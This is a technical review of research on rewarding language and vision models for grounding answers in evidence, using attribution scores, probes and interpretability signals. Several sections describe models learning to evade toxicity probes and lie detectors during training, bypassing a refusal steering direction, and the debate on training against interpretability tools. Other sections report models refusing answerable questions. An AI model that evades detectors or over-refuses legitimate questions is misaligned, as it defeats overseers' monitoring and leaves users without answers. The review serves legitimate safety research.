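With the gate, neither "Sydney", the document's false answer, nor "Canberra", the correct one, earns a reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. A reward for correctness alone would have taught it to keep the right answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise a correct answer that contradicts an erroneous document, and they leave balancing memory against context to future work.

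The gated reward can accidentally favour a good response. For example, "The document says Sydney, but the capital is Canberra" contains the reference answer, and its first half is much less likely without the document. If the model happens to sample a response like this and the training labels mark the document as supporting, the response would score highly.

The gate also depends on the reference answer being true. If whoever built the dataset took the reference answers from the documents, the gate accepts "Sydney" and rejects "Canberra".

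### What strict grounding costs

A strong enough dependence reward pushes a model toward answering only from its documents. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) studied the same restriction with prompts instead of training in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They split medical and HotpotQA questions into sub-questions and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B, which are all old models now. A strict prompt told the model to use only the retrieved text or reply that it had no answer. A soft prompt also allowed general knowledge, and a third prompt included no documents.

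The paper's summary says that strict grounding fell below the no-retrieval baseline "in 30% of cases", but it doesn't define the cases. An earlier passage says that results get worse on about 30% of questions under the soft prompt, citing an appendix that compares soft prompts with strict ones but omits the no-retrieval baseline. The 30% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often strict grounding does worse than answering from memory.

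The paper's averages are more informative. They give 15 comparisons, covering three models on two types of medical question and three levels of difficulty in HotpotQA. Strict prompting had a lower F1 than no retrieval in 13 of them, though some of the differences were tiny. The soft prompt matched or beat no retrieval in all 15. So the documents were useful on average, and the harm came from forbidding the model to use anything else.

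Strict prompting can score lower than no retrieval partly because a refusal scores zero. Asked about the descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without documents, changed its answer to "Bosnian" under the soft prompt and refused to answer under the strict prompt. In HotpotQA, strict prompting scored higher than no retrieval for all three models on questions where one document leads to another, but lower for all three on questions that compare two things. Models can probably answer more of the comparison questions from memory.

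The HotpotQA comparison also favours memory unfairly. Elchafei and colleagues wrote the sub-questions using annotated supporting facts, and some of them reveal the answer. One question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, and one of its sub-questions is "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?" The medical sub-questions don't have this problem, because GPT-4o mini wrote them from the questions alone. Strict prompting scored lower there in all six comparisons, so the basic finding holds.

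### Rewarding "unknown"

*Evidence-RL* describes a similar drawback after training. Some questions in ScienceQA, a science benchmark, come with a blank placeholder instead of a picture. In one, the model must choose the mass of a cement truck from 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The untrained model chose correctly, but the model trained with CED replied "Cannot determine from image", which was scored as wrong.

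The paper defends this refusal as the behaviour its reward is meant to produce. But the question needs only common knowledge. Refusing would be reasonable if it asked about a particular truck in a photograph. CED's reward gives no credit for declining, so the refusal is apparently a side effect. It seems limited, since *Evidence-RL* reports that accuracy on ScienceQA still rose from 90.8% to 93.6%.

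In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026) deliberately reward refusals. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three versions of each image. In the original, the model must find the evidence and answer. In the second, a mask covers the evidence, and the model must reply "unknown". In the third, the mask covers irrelevant regions and the model must answer as usual, so it can't learn to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

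When the evidence is masked, a correct answer gets the largest penalty. For example, "unknown" might earn 1, a wrong guess −0.5 and a correct answer −1.5. The reasoning is that a model that answers correctly without the evidence must have used a shortcut. But a model asked the colour of a stop sign can sensibly answer "red" with the sign covered, and that answer gets the lowest reward. A correct answer is also penalised when the mask misses part of the evidence and the model reads what is left, or when the model guesses right on a yes-or-no question, which happens half the time.

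Xu and colleagues tested the model on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. With the evidence masked, it declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% and 33.1% for two other systems trained to reason with images. When a different image replaced the original, it declined 61.4% of the time, so in both tests it still answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence. A model that always declined would score 100% on both tests, but this model's accuracy on intact images rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, so it hadn't simply learned to decline more often.

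The effect of the "unknown" reward is hard to isolate because the last step of training also added a reward for choosing the right regions. Compared with an earlier stage of training, the full method raised accuracy by 8.6 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, and by 12.6 points on VSR, which tests spatial relations. But the earlier stages had lowered both scores, so the gains over the untrained model were only 2.0 and 7.4 points.

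The last step reduced accuracy on only one benchmark in this comparison, ScienceQA, by 2.3 points. This could mean that the model now uses too little general knowledge, but accuracy rose on OK-VQA, which also requires outside knowledge. The data requirements are another drawback, because Xu and colleagues needed a language model to name the evidence, a detector to locate it and about 100,000 images. They note that the detectors sometimes make mistakes.

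### Rewarding abstention in text

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to documents but lets the model keep its memory. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient. If it declares the evidence insufficient, it may still answer from memory, but that answer doesn't affect the reward. Correct formatting earns 0.5, and correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient adds 1. When the model correctly judges the evidence sufficient, it also earns credit for matching the reference quotation and answer.

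Training examples with insufficient evidence were made by replacing each question's annotated passages with distractors. This requires annotations, although about 2,000 questions were enough. Repeated facts also cause a problem, because if one of the remaining passages states the answer, a model that finds and quotes it gets only the 0.5 reward for formatting.

Training Qwen3-4B involved a trade-off on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. When the retrieved passages contained the evidence, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. When they did not, the share of responses with a warning that it was missing rose from 42.2% to 74.9%. The test had 1,200 questions with the evidence and 251 without it, so the model lost about 55 correct answers and gained about 82 correct warnings. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the training is worthwhile only when the evidence is missing for more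 than about 12% of questions.

Some of those warnings may have replaced correct answers. Zhao and colleagues count a response as wrong if it lacks the warning, even when the answer from memory is right. The reward also does nothing to keep answers from memory accurate.

On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B improved both when the evidence was present and when it was missing. Llama-3.1-8B had been refusing too much, and training overcorrected it. Its accuracy with evidence rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, but it flagged only 44.6% of the missing evidence, down from 89.2%. TrustAlign, an earlier method that trains on preference pairs, made Qwen3-4B refuse too much. The model flagged 96.6% of the missing evidence but answered only 11.5% of the answerable questions correctly.

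### Obeying the context or being right

GRACE and DeFacto address missing evidence but not false evidence. Under GRACE's rules, a document that names Sydney as the capital would be sufficient evidence, and the model should quote it. A removal test can't expose the error, because the drop for "Sydney" is 4.0 whether the document is true or false. A true document about a recent change can produce the same numbers. If a country elected a new president after the model's training ended, a document reporting the result will make the model's remembered answer less likely and the new name far more likely, as the false document did for Canberra and Sydney.

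The designer therefore has to decide what the reference answer should be when the document and the model's memory disagree. Someone who asks what notice period a contract requires wants the figure in the contract, however unusual it is, but someone who asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug wants the right figure, even if the retrieved leaflet contains a misprint. A model trained on reference answers that follow the documents will repeat the misprint, while one trained on answers that follow the facts will learn to override its documents and will sometimes replace a correct figure with an outdated one from memory.

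A designer could train on both kinds of question and specify the desired behaviour in the prompt, but this needs labelled conflicts of both kinds and users who know which behaviour they need. If a person will read the output, the model can report the disagreement and give both answers. Software that fills in a single field can use only one answer, so its designer must choose between the document and the model's memory, and either choice will lead to some errors.

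## What happens when training optimises an interpretability signal

An attribution score may stop measuring how much a model uses its evidence once the model is trained to raise that score, even when the designer has decided which answer the model should give. Researchers mostly validated these scores on models that had not been trained on them. Training can raise a score in three ways without improving grounding. The form of the output can change, as when a model pads its answers or cuts its reasoning to a few words. The answer can become less likely when the evidence is missing, which widens the gap that a removal test measures. Or the model's internals can change so that attention weights or a detector's readings no longer indicate whether the model is using the evidence.

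### Lowering the comparison term

Suppose an answer has log-probability −1 with the document and −3 without it, so its removal reward is 2. If the log-probability without the document falls to −5, the reward doubles to 4, but the answer's probability with the document is still 37%. Only its probability without the document has changed, from 5% to 0.7%.

These numbers could mean that the model used to guess when the document was missing and now replies that it can't find the answer, which would be harmless. They could also mean that the model reads the document exactly as it did before and has only become less likely to write this answer when the document is missing.

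CTRL-RAG's perplexity curves have this ambiguity, because the answers kept becoming less likely without the key document after their likelihood with all the documents had levelled off. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model was moving away from its memory and learning to answer strictly from the documents. That fits the curves, but so does a drop in the comparison term alone. The answers may also have changed, for example by including more document numbers and copied dates, which raise perplexity when the document is missing. The paper's perplexity formula uses an answer's total log-likelihood instead of the average per token, so longer answers tend to score higher, and the answers did grow early in training.

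Accuracy without documents stayed about the same, so training hadn't simply erased the model's knowledge, but this only partly addresses the worry. In the example above, the answer's probability without the document fell from 5% to 0.7%. The model would probably have given a different answer even at 5%, so the fall wouldn't affect accuracy. The accuracy test also removes every document, whereas the reward calculation removes one and leaves the irrelevant ones. A model could therefore stop answering from memory when given only irrelevant documents but still do so when given none.

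Training pushes harder to lower the comparison term, the answer's probability without the document, when the score is a loss than when it is a reward. GRPO makes answers more likely if their probability falls further when the document is removed, but it does not calculate how changing the weights would alter those falls. If a change lowered the comparison term equally for all eight answers, their relative scores would stay the same, provided they were equally long and already above the threshold. The term can still fall as a side effect, but GRPO doesn't directly train the model to lower it. An attribution loss like PAPO's does, because its gradient passes through both terms. In CTRL-RAG, a change in the answers probably explains more of the result than a lower comparison term does.

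A simple way to separate these explanations would be to save a set of answers from before training and score them again with later versions of the model. If the answers became less likely without the document but no more likely with it, the comparison term would have fallen on its own. Berger and colleagues used fixed text in this way to show that Self-Saliency had hardly changed the model's attention. Tan and colleagues do not report such a test.

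### Training against a detector

Explanations of a network's predictions can change while the predictions stay the same. The most direct experiments on this problem use probes instead of attribution scores. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at some layer, to estimate whether a property such as toxicity is present.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and a collection of toxic internet comments. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses to tell toxic ones from harmless ones. They then used the probes in two kinds of training.

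For preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. Supervised training taught the model to imitate the toxic comments themselves, with an extra loss term that penalised the toxicity the probe measured in its activations. The supervised method could help a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

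Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. After training, Wehner and Fritz measured the AUC of the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes fitted to the trained model. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
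| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training reduced toxicity and left the probes accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored the original model's replies before training began, and DPO then used only the text of those replies. The model could not lower its loss by changing its activations to fool the probe, because the probe was no longer involved. SelfCite likewise uses its removal score to choose pairs before training.

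In supervised training, the gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations. The single training probe had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without a probe, so the model had partly evaded it. A refitted probe reached 0.973, so the activations still contained the information about toxicity, but in a slightly different direction.

These are small effects from one run per setting. With 100 test comments, the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The largest drop in AUC came from preference training with a text classifier, which didn't involve a probe, so a detector can lose accuracy without the model having learned to evade it. A probe can also become less useful in practice without its AUC changing. If training lowers all of its scores by a similar amount, their order and the AUC stay the same, but fewer scores will reach a fixed detection threshold.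 Wehner and Fritz believe that this happened to some extent in their supervised runs, and that lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

Reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a detector. Gupta and Jenner, cited by Wehner and Fritz, found that models trained this way could learn to evade ordinary linear probes. Probes that weight the tokens with attention, or take the maximum over them, were harder to evade.

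### Reading a frozen copy instead

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used probes in reinforcement learning but did not run them on the model being trained. The model, Gemma-3-12B, writes long factual answers, and two probes find the claims in each answer and flag those that are probably false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim in a short response. Another probe estimates whether the response has fixed the problem, and the reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

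The reward probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the response. The activations of the model in training don't affect the probe, so the model can raise its reward only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy.

Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of this after 360 training steps. They used the reward probe to select the best of 32 responses, running it on activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The share of successful corrections and retractions was almost the same either way, though they checked only one training run. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs compared for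 completeness, clarity and accuracy.

The headline result of 58% fewer hallucinations is for the whole system. The trained model alone produced 10% fewer. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made its later claims more reliable, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but concede that further training might change this.

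### Training the detector with the model

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) attaches a small detector to a middle layer of the model and trains it to flag each token that the supplied documents do not support. Training adds the detector's loss to the usual next-token loss with equal weight, and both gradients reach the model's earlier layers. This rewards the model for making unsupported tokens easier to detect, rather than for evading the detector.

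However, the detector's loss does not discourage the model from writing unsupported tokens. A model that invents a date and makes it perfectly detectable has a low loss. Even so, Llama-2-7B hallucinated much less after this training:

| | Untrained | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Trained with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Documents contain the answer | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% |
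| Documents lack the answer | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of questions refused | 23.0% | 66.6% | 45.2% |

The questions concern facts published after May 2024, which Llama-2-7B could not have learned in pretraining, so an answer supported by the documents very probably came from those documents. The middle layer also separated supported from unsupported tokens better, with AUC rising from 0.789 to 0.896.

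The middle column was meant to show what fine-tuning achieves without a detector, but it is a poor control. Its figures imply that the model refused about 58% of the questions it could have answered. Since 61% of its responses to those questions counted as hallucinated, some of the refusals must have been included. The two methods also appear to have trained on different text. According to the paper's formulas, the joint method trained on the annotated responses of four models, including their mistakes, while the control trained on reference answers. Training on the same responses with the detector's loss switched off would have isolated the detector's effect. With Qwen3-4B, a much better model, the hallucination rate fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%, and there was no fine-tuned control.

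### When a detector responds to too much

A detector can remain accurate and still train the wrong thing, if it responds to more than its target. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested several ways of controlling which traits a model picks up from preference data. In the one they call reward shaping, they subtract a detector's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × detector score

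In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning a single formatting habit, such as bold text, emoji or tables. They measured the outcome by searching the model's responses for the formatting, so fooling the detector would not have improved the result. The targeted habits declined, often close to their level before preference training, but so did habits that were not targeted. Linear probes for individual habits seemed to respond to formatted text in general. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many narrow components, were more selective but removed less of the formatting.

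A grounding detector could have the same weakness. Grounded answers tend to contain document numbers, quotations and phrases such as "according to the report". If the detector responds to these, it would train the model to write them whether or not it used the documents.

Another of Bhalla and colleagues' methods used activation steering during training. They had found a direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to refuse a request. They added this direction while training the model on preferred responses, hoping to strengthen its refusals of harmful requests. After training, adding the direction had less effect on refusals than before, and recomputing it from the trained model recovered only part of the effect. They suggest that the model learned to bypass the intervention because the preference data was teaching it to comply with harmful requests. Adding the direction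 while training on the rejected responses worked better and did less damage.

Reward shaping was the most consistent method for protecting refusals, across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when Bhalla and colleagues used it to make a model more playful, its benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion to λ. With general sycophancy, a larger λ barely changed the behaviour, and very large values still reduced benchmark scores. The researchers put this down to the data, which contained few examples of sycophancy outside physics questions. Attribution rewards have a similar limit when a model can answer most of its training questions from memory.

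### The debate

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known warnings against training on an interpretability signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the same case in "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025). On this view, developers should train only on a model's outputs and reserve interpretability tools for finding out how the model produces them.

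Suppose a detector catches 90 of a model's 100 lies. After training that penalises detected lies, the detector catches only one. The model may have become honest, or it may tell as many lies as before in ways that the detector misses. The detector cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer can no longer use it to check whether the model is honest.

Supporters reply that outputs alone provide too little information. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate, and ordinary training offers no way to keep one lesson without the other. Looking inside the model could show which lessons an example teaches. Correctness rewards, which ignore where an answer came from, have the same problem. Probes are also cheap. Prasad and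 colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that having Gemini check the claims with web searches would have cost $344,000.

Goodfire accepts that training on a tool may make it unreliable for testing, and proposes using different tools for each. Training needs fast tools, but tests before release can take much longer. If all the tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, however, one change in the model could make them all fail. Tools may also become outdated as the meaning of a model's components changes during training. Goodfire describes its solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

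A reply to the forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) argues that choosing which lessons a model learns doesn't avoid the problem, because optimisation pressure moves to the parts of the model that nobody understands. This is a fair objection to any claim that the problem is solved, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. In the experiments above, the effect ranged from negligible to moderate.

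Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward way of training language models on these tools, but argues that the danger depends on what the reward can change. If the reward can't directly change the part of the system that the tool reads, training can't directly corrupt the reading. Byrnes compares this to human compassion, where believing that a friend is suffering can be unpleasant without the unpleasantness changing the belief. In a later footnote, though, Byrnes adds that if the system happens to try a deceptive plan that escapes the detector, the reward will still reinforce it. Frozen copies have this weakness too, since a model that happens to write text that fools the copy will learn to write more of it.

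*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different condition, which is to train on interpretability tools only once, at the end, and run evaluations on the version from before that step. The concern is that if training repeatedly removes the bad behaviour a tool detects, and further training for ability produces more, only well-hidden behaviour will survive after many rounds. Grounding rewards generally don't meet this condition, because GRPO applies them alongside a reward for correct answers over many steps.

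### How far the warning applies to grounding

The debate is mostly about deception, where a detector may be the only evidence of what a model is hiding. Grounding is easier to check from a model's behaviour. Someone can change the notice period in a contract from 30 days to 60 and see whether the answer changes too. Misleading attention weights would not help a model pass this behavioural test. Making an attribution score unreliable is therefore less serious than making a lie detector unreliable, as long as someone also runs the behavioural test.

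Attribution scores also differ in how easily they can diverge from the model's behaviour. Attention weights can change while the evidence still reaches the answer through other layers, as in EASE. A removal score is computed from the probabilities of the answer itself, so for a given answer, scored by the current model, it can rise only if that answer has become more sensitive to the removed text. This sensitivity may be useless, as when the comparison term falls on its own, but the score still measures dependence.

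The warning applies more strongly when a developer also uses attribution for security. ContextCite can find malicious instructions in a prompt, but it isn't clear whether it would work as well on a model trained on removal scores, and Tan and colleagues do not report testing this. The risk would be greater if training penalised dependence on untrusted sources, because the model would then have learned to produce low scores for them, as with the lie detector.

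### Which safeguards work

An independent attribution check measures how much a trained model depends on the evidence, using a method that was not part of its training. EASE's image-masking test is among the best examples. Other checks exposed weaknesses. For example, EvidenceRL's gains shrank when measured with a second entailment model. If a model's training reward was computed by removing text, another test that deletes text is only partly independent. Editing the evidence so that the correct answer changes is a better check, because a model that has merely become sensitive to missing text won't necessarily give the new answer.

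A frozen scorer prevents a model from raising its score by changing its own internals or lowering the comparison term. It doesn't prevent changes in form, such as the padding in Hsu and colleagues' reproduction of CTRL-RAG. Prasad and colleagues had better results, perhaps partly because their reward also required legible and relevant text. They say more work is needed to establish how well the frozen scorer prevents evasion. An obvious test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a frozen scorer and one with a scorer that changes during training.

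Researchers have tested correctness gates mainly for their effect on accuracy, and the results depend on how the score is calculated. When the score was the largest fall, CTRL-RAG's gate did better on question answering than adding the correctness reward. When the score was the average fall, the gate did slightly worse on question answering (83.1 against 83.3) and clearly worse on faithfulness (78.2 against 79.5). Gates also let padded correct answers through.

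A matched comparison subtracts the effect of removing something irrelevant. In the earlier example, removing the supporting document lowers the answer's log-probability by 2, from −1 to −3. Suppose removing an irrelevant document lowers it by 0.1, to −1.1. The difference is 1.9. If training makes the answer more fragile, so that every removal lowers the log-probability by a further 2, the simple reward rises from 2 to 4 but the difference stays at 1.9. This comparison would require one more pass per answer, and CTRL-RAG does not make it. *Evidence-RL* does so for images but does not include a model trained without the subtraction, so the subtraction's effect on training remains untested.

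The evidence for small weights is strongest for attribution losses, since PAPO's training collapsed at higher weights. When attribution is part of the reward, however, lowering the weight may barely reduce the incentive. If four correct answers have attribution scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, a weight of 0.01 gives them rewards of 1.009, 1.005, 1.005 and 1.001. GRPO normalises these to advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and a weight of 1 would give the same advantages. The weight matters only in groups where some answers are right and others wrong, so on questions that the model always answers correctly, the attribution score determines the whole update. *Faithful-MR1* avoids this by normalising the two rewards separately and applying the weight afterwards.

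## Whether the training generalises

Attribution training can generalise in several ways, and a study can show one without the others. Suppose a company trains a model with an attribution reward on questions about Wikipedia articles, then uses it to answer questions about contracts. Its answers might become more accurate. They might also depend more on the contract, which is a separate result because accuracy can rise for other reasons. The model might also depend more on other types of source, such as the output of a tool. Another company might repeat the training on a different base model and see the same benefit.

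### What a convincing test needs

For a fair comparison, researchers train the same base model with and without the attribution score, using the same questions and about the same computation. CED's comparison with a correctness reward, for example, used the same data and number of steps.

The test also needs a run in which the score has the same weight but the evidence labels are wrong, for example because they have been shuffled between questions. Even when the labels are wrong, an extra loss can help by preventing overfitting, and an extra reward can help by breaking ties between answers. If accuracy on the contracts is 60% after training for correctness alone, 66% with the attribution reward and 65% with the same reward but shuffled labels, then correct labels account for only one of the six points gained.

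Finally, researchers need to measure how much the trained model's answers depend on the evidence in the new material, using a method that the training did not use. It would be enough to change the notice period in a contract and check whether the answer changes. Without such a test, the six-point gain could come from better reading, better formatting or better guesses.

### Gains from looking in the wrong place

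Work on visual question answering showed early on why the wrong labels matter. In 2019, two methods called HINT and SCR trained models to be more sensitive to the parts of an image that people considered relevant. Both did well on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. For example, if the answer to most colour questions is "white" in training and "red" in the test, a model that guesses from the question alone will get most of those test questions wrong.

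Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with cues that pointed to the wrong places. Test accuracy, averaged over five runs, was:

| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| New random regions in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

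None of the differences between the kinds of cue was statistically significant. Models trained with relevant cues and models trained with wrong cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss made the models rely less on which answers were common in training. With relevant cues, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and validation, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. They also dropped the cues and trained the model to give every answer, including the correct one, a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the questions. With this crude penalty, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

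The relevant cues had some effect. The region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant regions for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, a higher share than with wrong cues. But Shrestha and colleagues measured influence with the same gradients that the methods train, and the higher share did not improve accuracy.

The same doubt applies to newer tests in which the evidence contradicts expectations, such as FREAK's pictures of glasses with one arm. Any training that makes a model less confident in its usual guesses could raise the score, even if it doesn't improve the model's perception.

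Later studies that ran such controls got different results. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined losses that trained a model to answer from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when it saw only irrelevant ones, and to produce importance scores that matched people's. This raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points on a version of CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, in which the common answers had shifted. The improvement disappeared with random labels. Unlike HINT and SCR, VisFIS trains on altered images as well as on gradients, which may be why correct labels mattered.

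Ying and colleagues also checked whether measures of good reasoning, such as accuracy when only the relevant regions are visible, predicted which models would perform well on the shifted data. These measures were no better at predicting this than ordinary accuracy, so a dependence test can't replace a test on new data.

Training with correct labels can also fail because the model's input is missing information. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that VQA models receive features extracted from the image, which often lack what is needed to answer the question. If the features for a dog don't identify it as a dog, training the model to rely on them teaches it little. When Reich and Schultz corrected the test conditions, the grounding methods became much more effective.

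The problem also appears with text. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) describes models trained with written explanations to identify relationships stated in text. Randomly corrupting the explanations did not significantly change their effect. The paper attributes the benefit to the extra trainable text, and text that needed no human annotation worked about as well.

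### Highlighted words and unfamiliar reviews

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied explanation regularisation, which trains a text classifier to give high attribution scores to the words that people highlighted as reasons for the label. They trained BigBird, a small language model, on short movie reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. They tried 18 combinations of three ways to compute the scores and six ways to compare them with the highlights.

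None of the versions did significantly better than the baseline on the original type of review, but several did on the others. One that trained the final layer's attention raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.2% on Amazon reviews, from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp reviews and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long movie reviews. The last gain is uncertain because there were only three runs per version and the baseline's standard deviation on that dataset was 6.8 points. The results also depended heavily on the choice of loss. The version that did best at judging whether one sentence follows from another raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2 to 55.3, but the same loss lowered accuracy on long movie reviews to 84.5%.

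Joshi and colleagues also tested models on sets of texts in which small edits change the correct label. For movie reviews, the attention version got every text in a set right 81.3% of the time, up from 73.9%. For sentence pairs, the figure rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. In another experiment, a general list of emotional words often worked about as well as highlights made for each review, so the benefit didn't require precise highlights.

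*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) used the same model and training reviews but ran each version 15 times. The gain on long movie reviews shrank to 2.1 points of F1, and the gains on three other datasets were between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs doing very badly.

They then checked whether the model relied more on the highlighted words, using attribution methods that were not used in training. ALTI and DecompX trace information through all the layers of the model. The first three columns below show how well each method's scores separate highlighted words from the rest (100 is perfect, 50 is chance). The last two show F1 on unfamiliar reviews.

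| Training | Final-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | Long movie reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Loss on final-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Strict loss on attention across all layers | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

In the second row, the trained score more than doubled, while the other two rose slightly or not at all. The model could reduce the loss in its final layer and still use words that were not highlighted in the layers below. In the third row, the training had to keep the loss close to its lowest achievable value, and the model relied more on the highlighted words by all three measures, but it became worse at classifying unfamiliar reviews.

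The classifier also became worse on familiar data, where F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1, so the strict loss damaged it generally. People may have left useful words unhighlighted. Ferreira and colleagues take the result as evidence against the supposed link between relying on highlighted words and doing well on new data. It also shows why EASE needed to mask the image, since a higher attention score in the one layer it trains would have been weak evidence that the model used the image.

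### Changing the input instead of penalising its gradient

The gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 has a different weakness. It makes a prediction insensitive to tiny changes around each training example, but does not constrain the prediction further away. A prediction can have zero slope when an irrelevant feature is 0 and when it is 1, yet still climb from 0.1 to 0.9 in between. Making the whole function very smooth prevents this, but also makes the model less responsive to the features it needs.

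Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, therefore changed the irrelevant features during training and required the model to keep giving the right answer. Their loss is

loss(x) + α × max loss(x + ε·m)

where m marks the irrelevant features and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a set size. In practice, a search finds a change that is nearly the most harmful. They compared this with the gradient penalty on three datasets with known shortcuts. The figures are accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst:

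| Training | Digits with a decoy | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Harmful changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The digits were harder than those in the 2017 experiment because the decoy filled half the image and could appear on either side. The search can't find every harmful change among so many irrelevant pixels, so adding the gradient penalty helped a lot. On the plant images, using harmful changes alone did slightly better than combining them with the penalty.

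A fourth dataset, of ordinary photographs, included a measure of whether noise in the relevant region affects the model more than noise elsewhere. This measure rose from 47.9 with standard training to 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with harmful changes and 65.0 with both. It is only partly an independent check, because two of the methods train on noise in the irrelevant regions. Average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, but only to 94.6% with both.

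The removal tests in recent rewards make large changes to the input, so they avoid the problem with tiny changes. But Heo and colleagues also show that a model can learn to ignore irrelevant input without any attribution score. The equivalent for language models would be to rewrite the irrelevant documents, keep the reference answer and train on correctness. This would be a useful baseline, which an attribution reward should outperform to justify its extra passes through the model.

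### From scientific papers to Wikipedia pages

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Look as You Think*, tested transfer between types of document. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about page screenshots and to give a page number and bounding box for the evidence behind each reasoning step. They first taught the model the format using examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and people checked, then trained it with GRPO on 5% of the available questions.

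The reward has parts for a correct answer, valid formatting and a final box that overlaps the annotated evidence. Another part rewards the reasoning, but only if the answer is correct. The model being trained gets half of this part if the text of every step matches the contents of its box well enough, as measured by a retrieval model. It gets the other half if the boxes don't overlap too much, which discourages it from reusing one large box.

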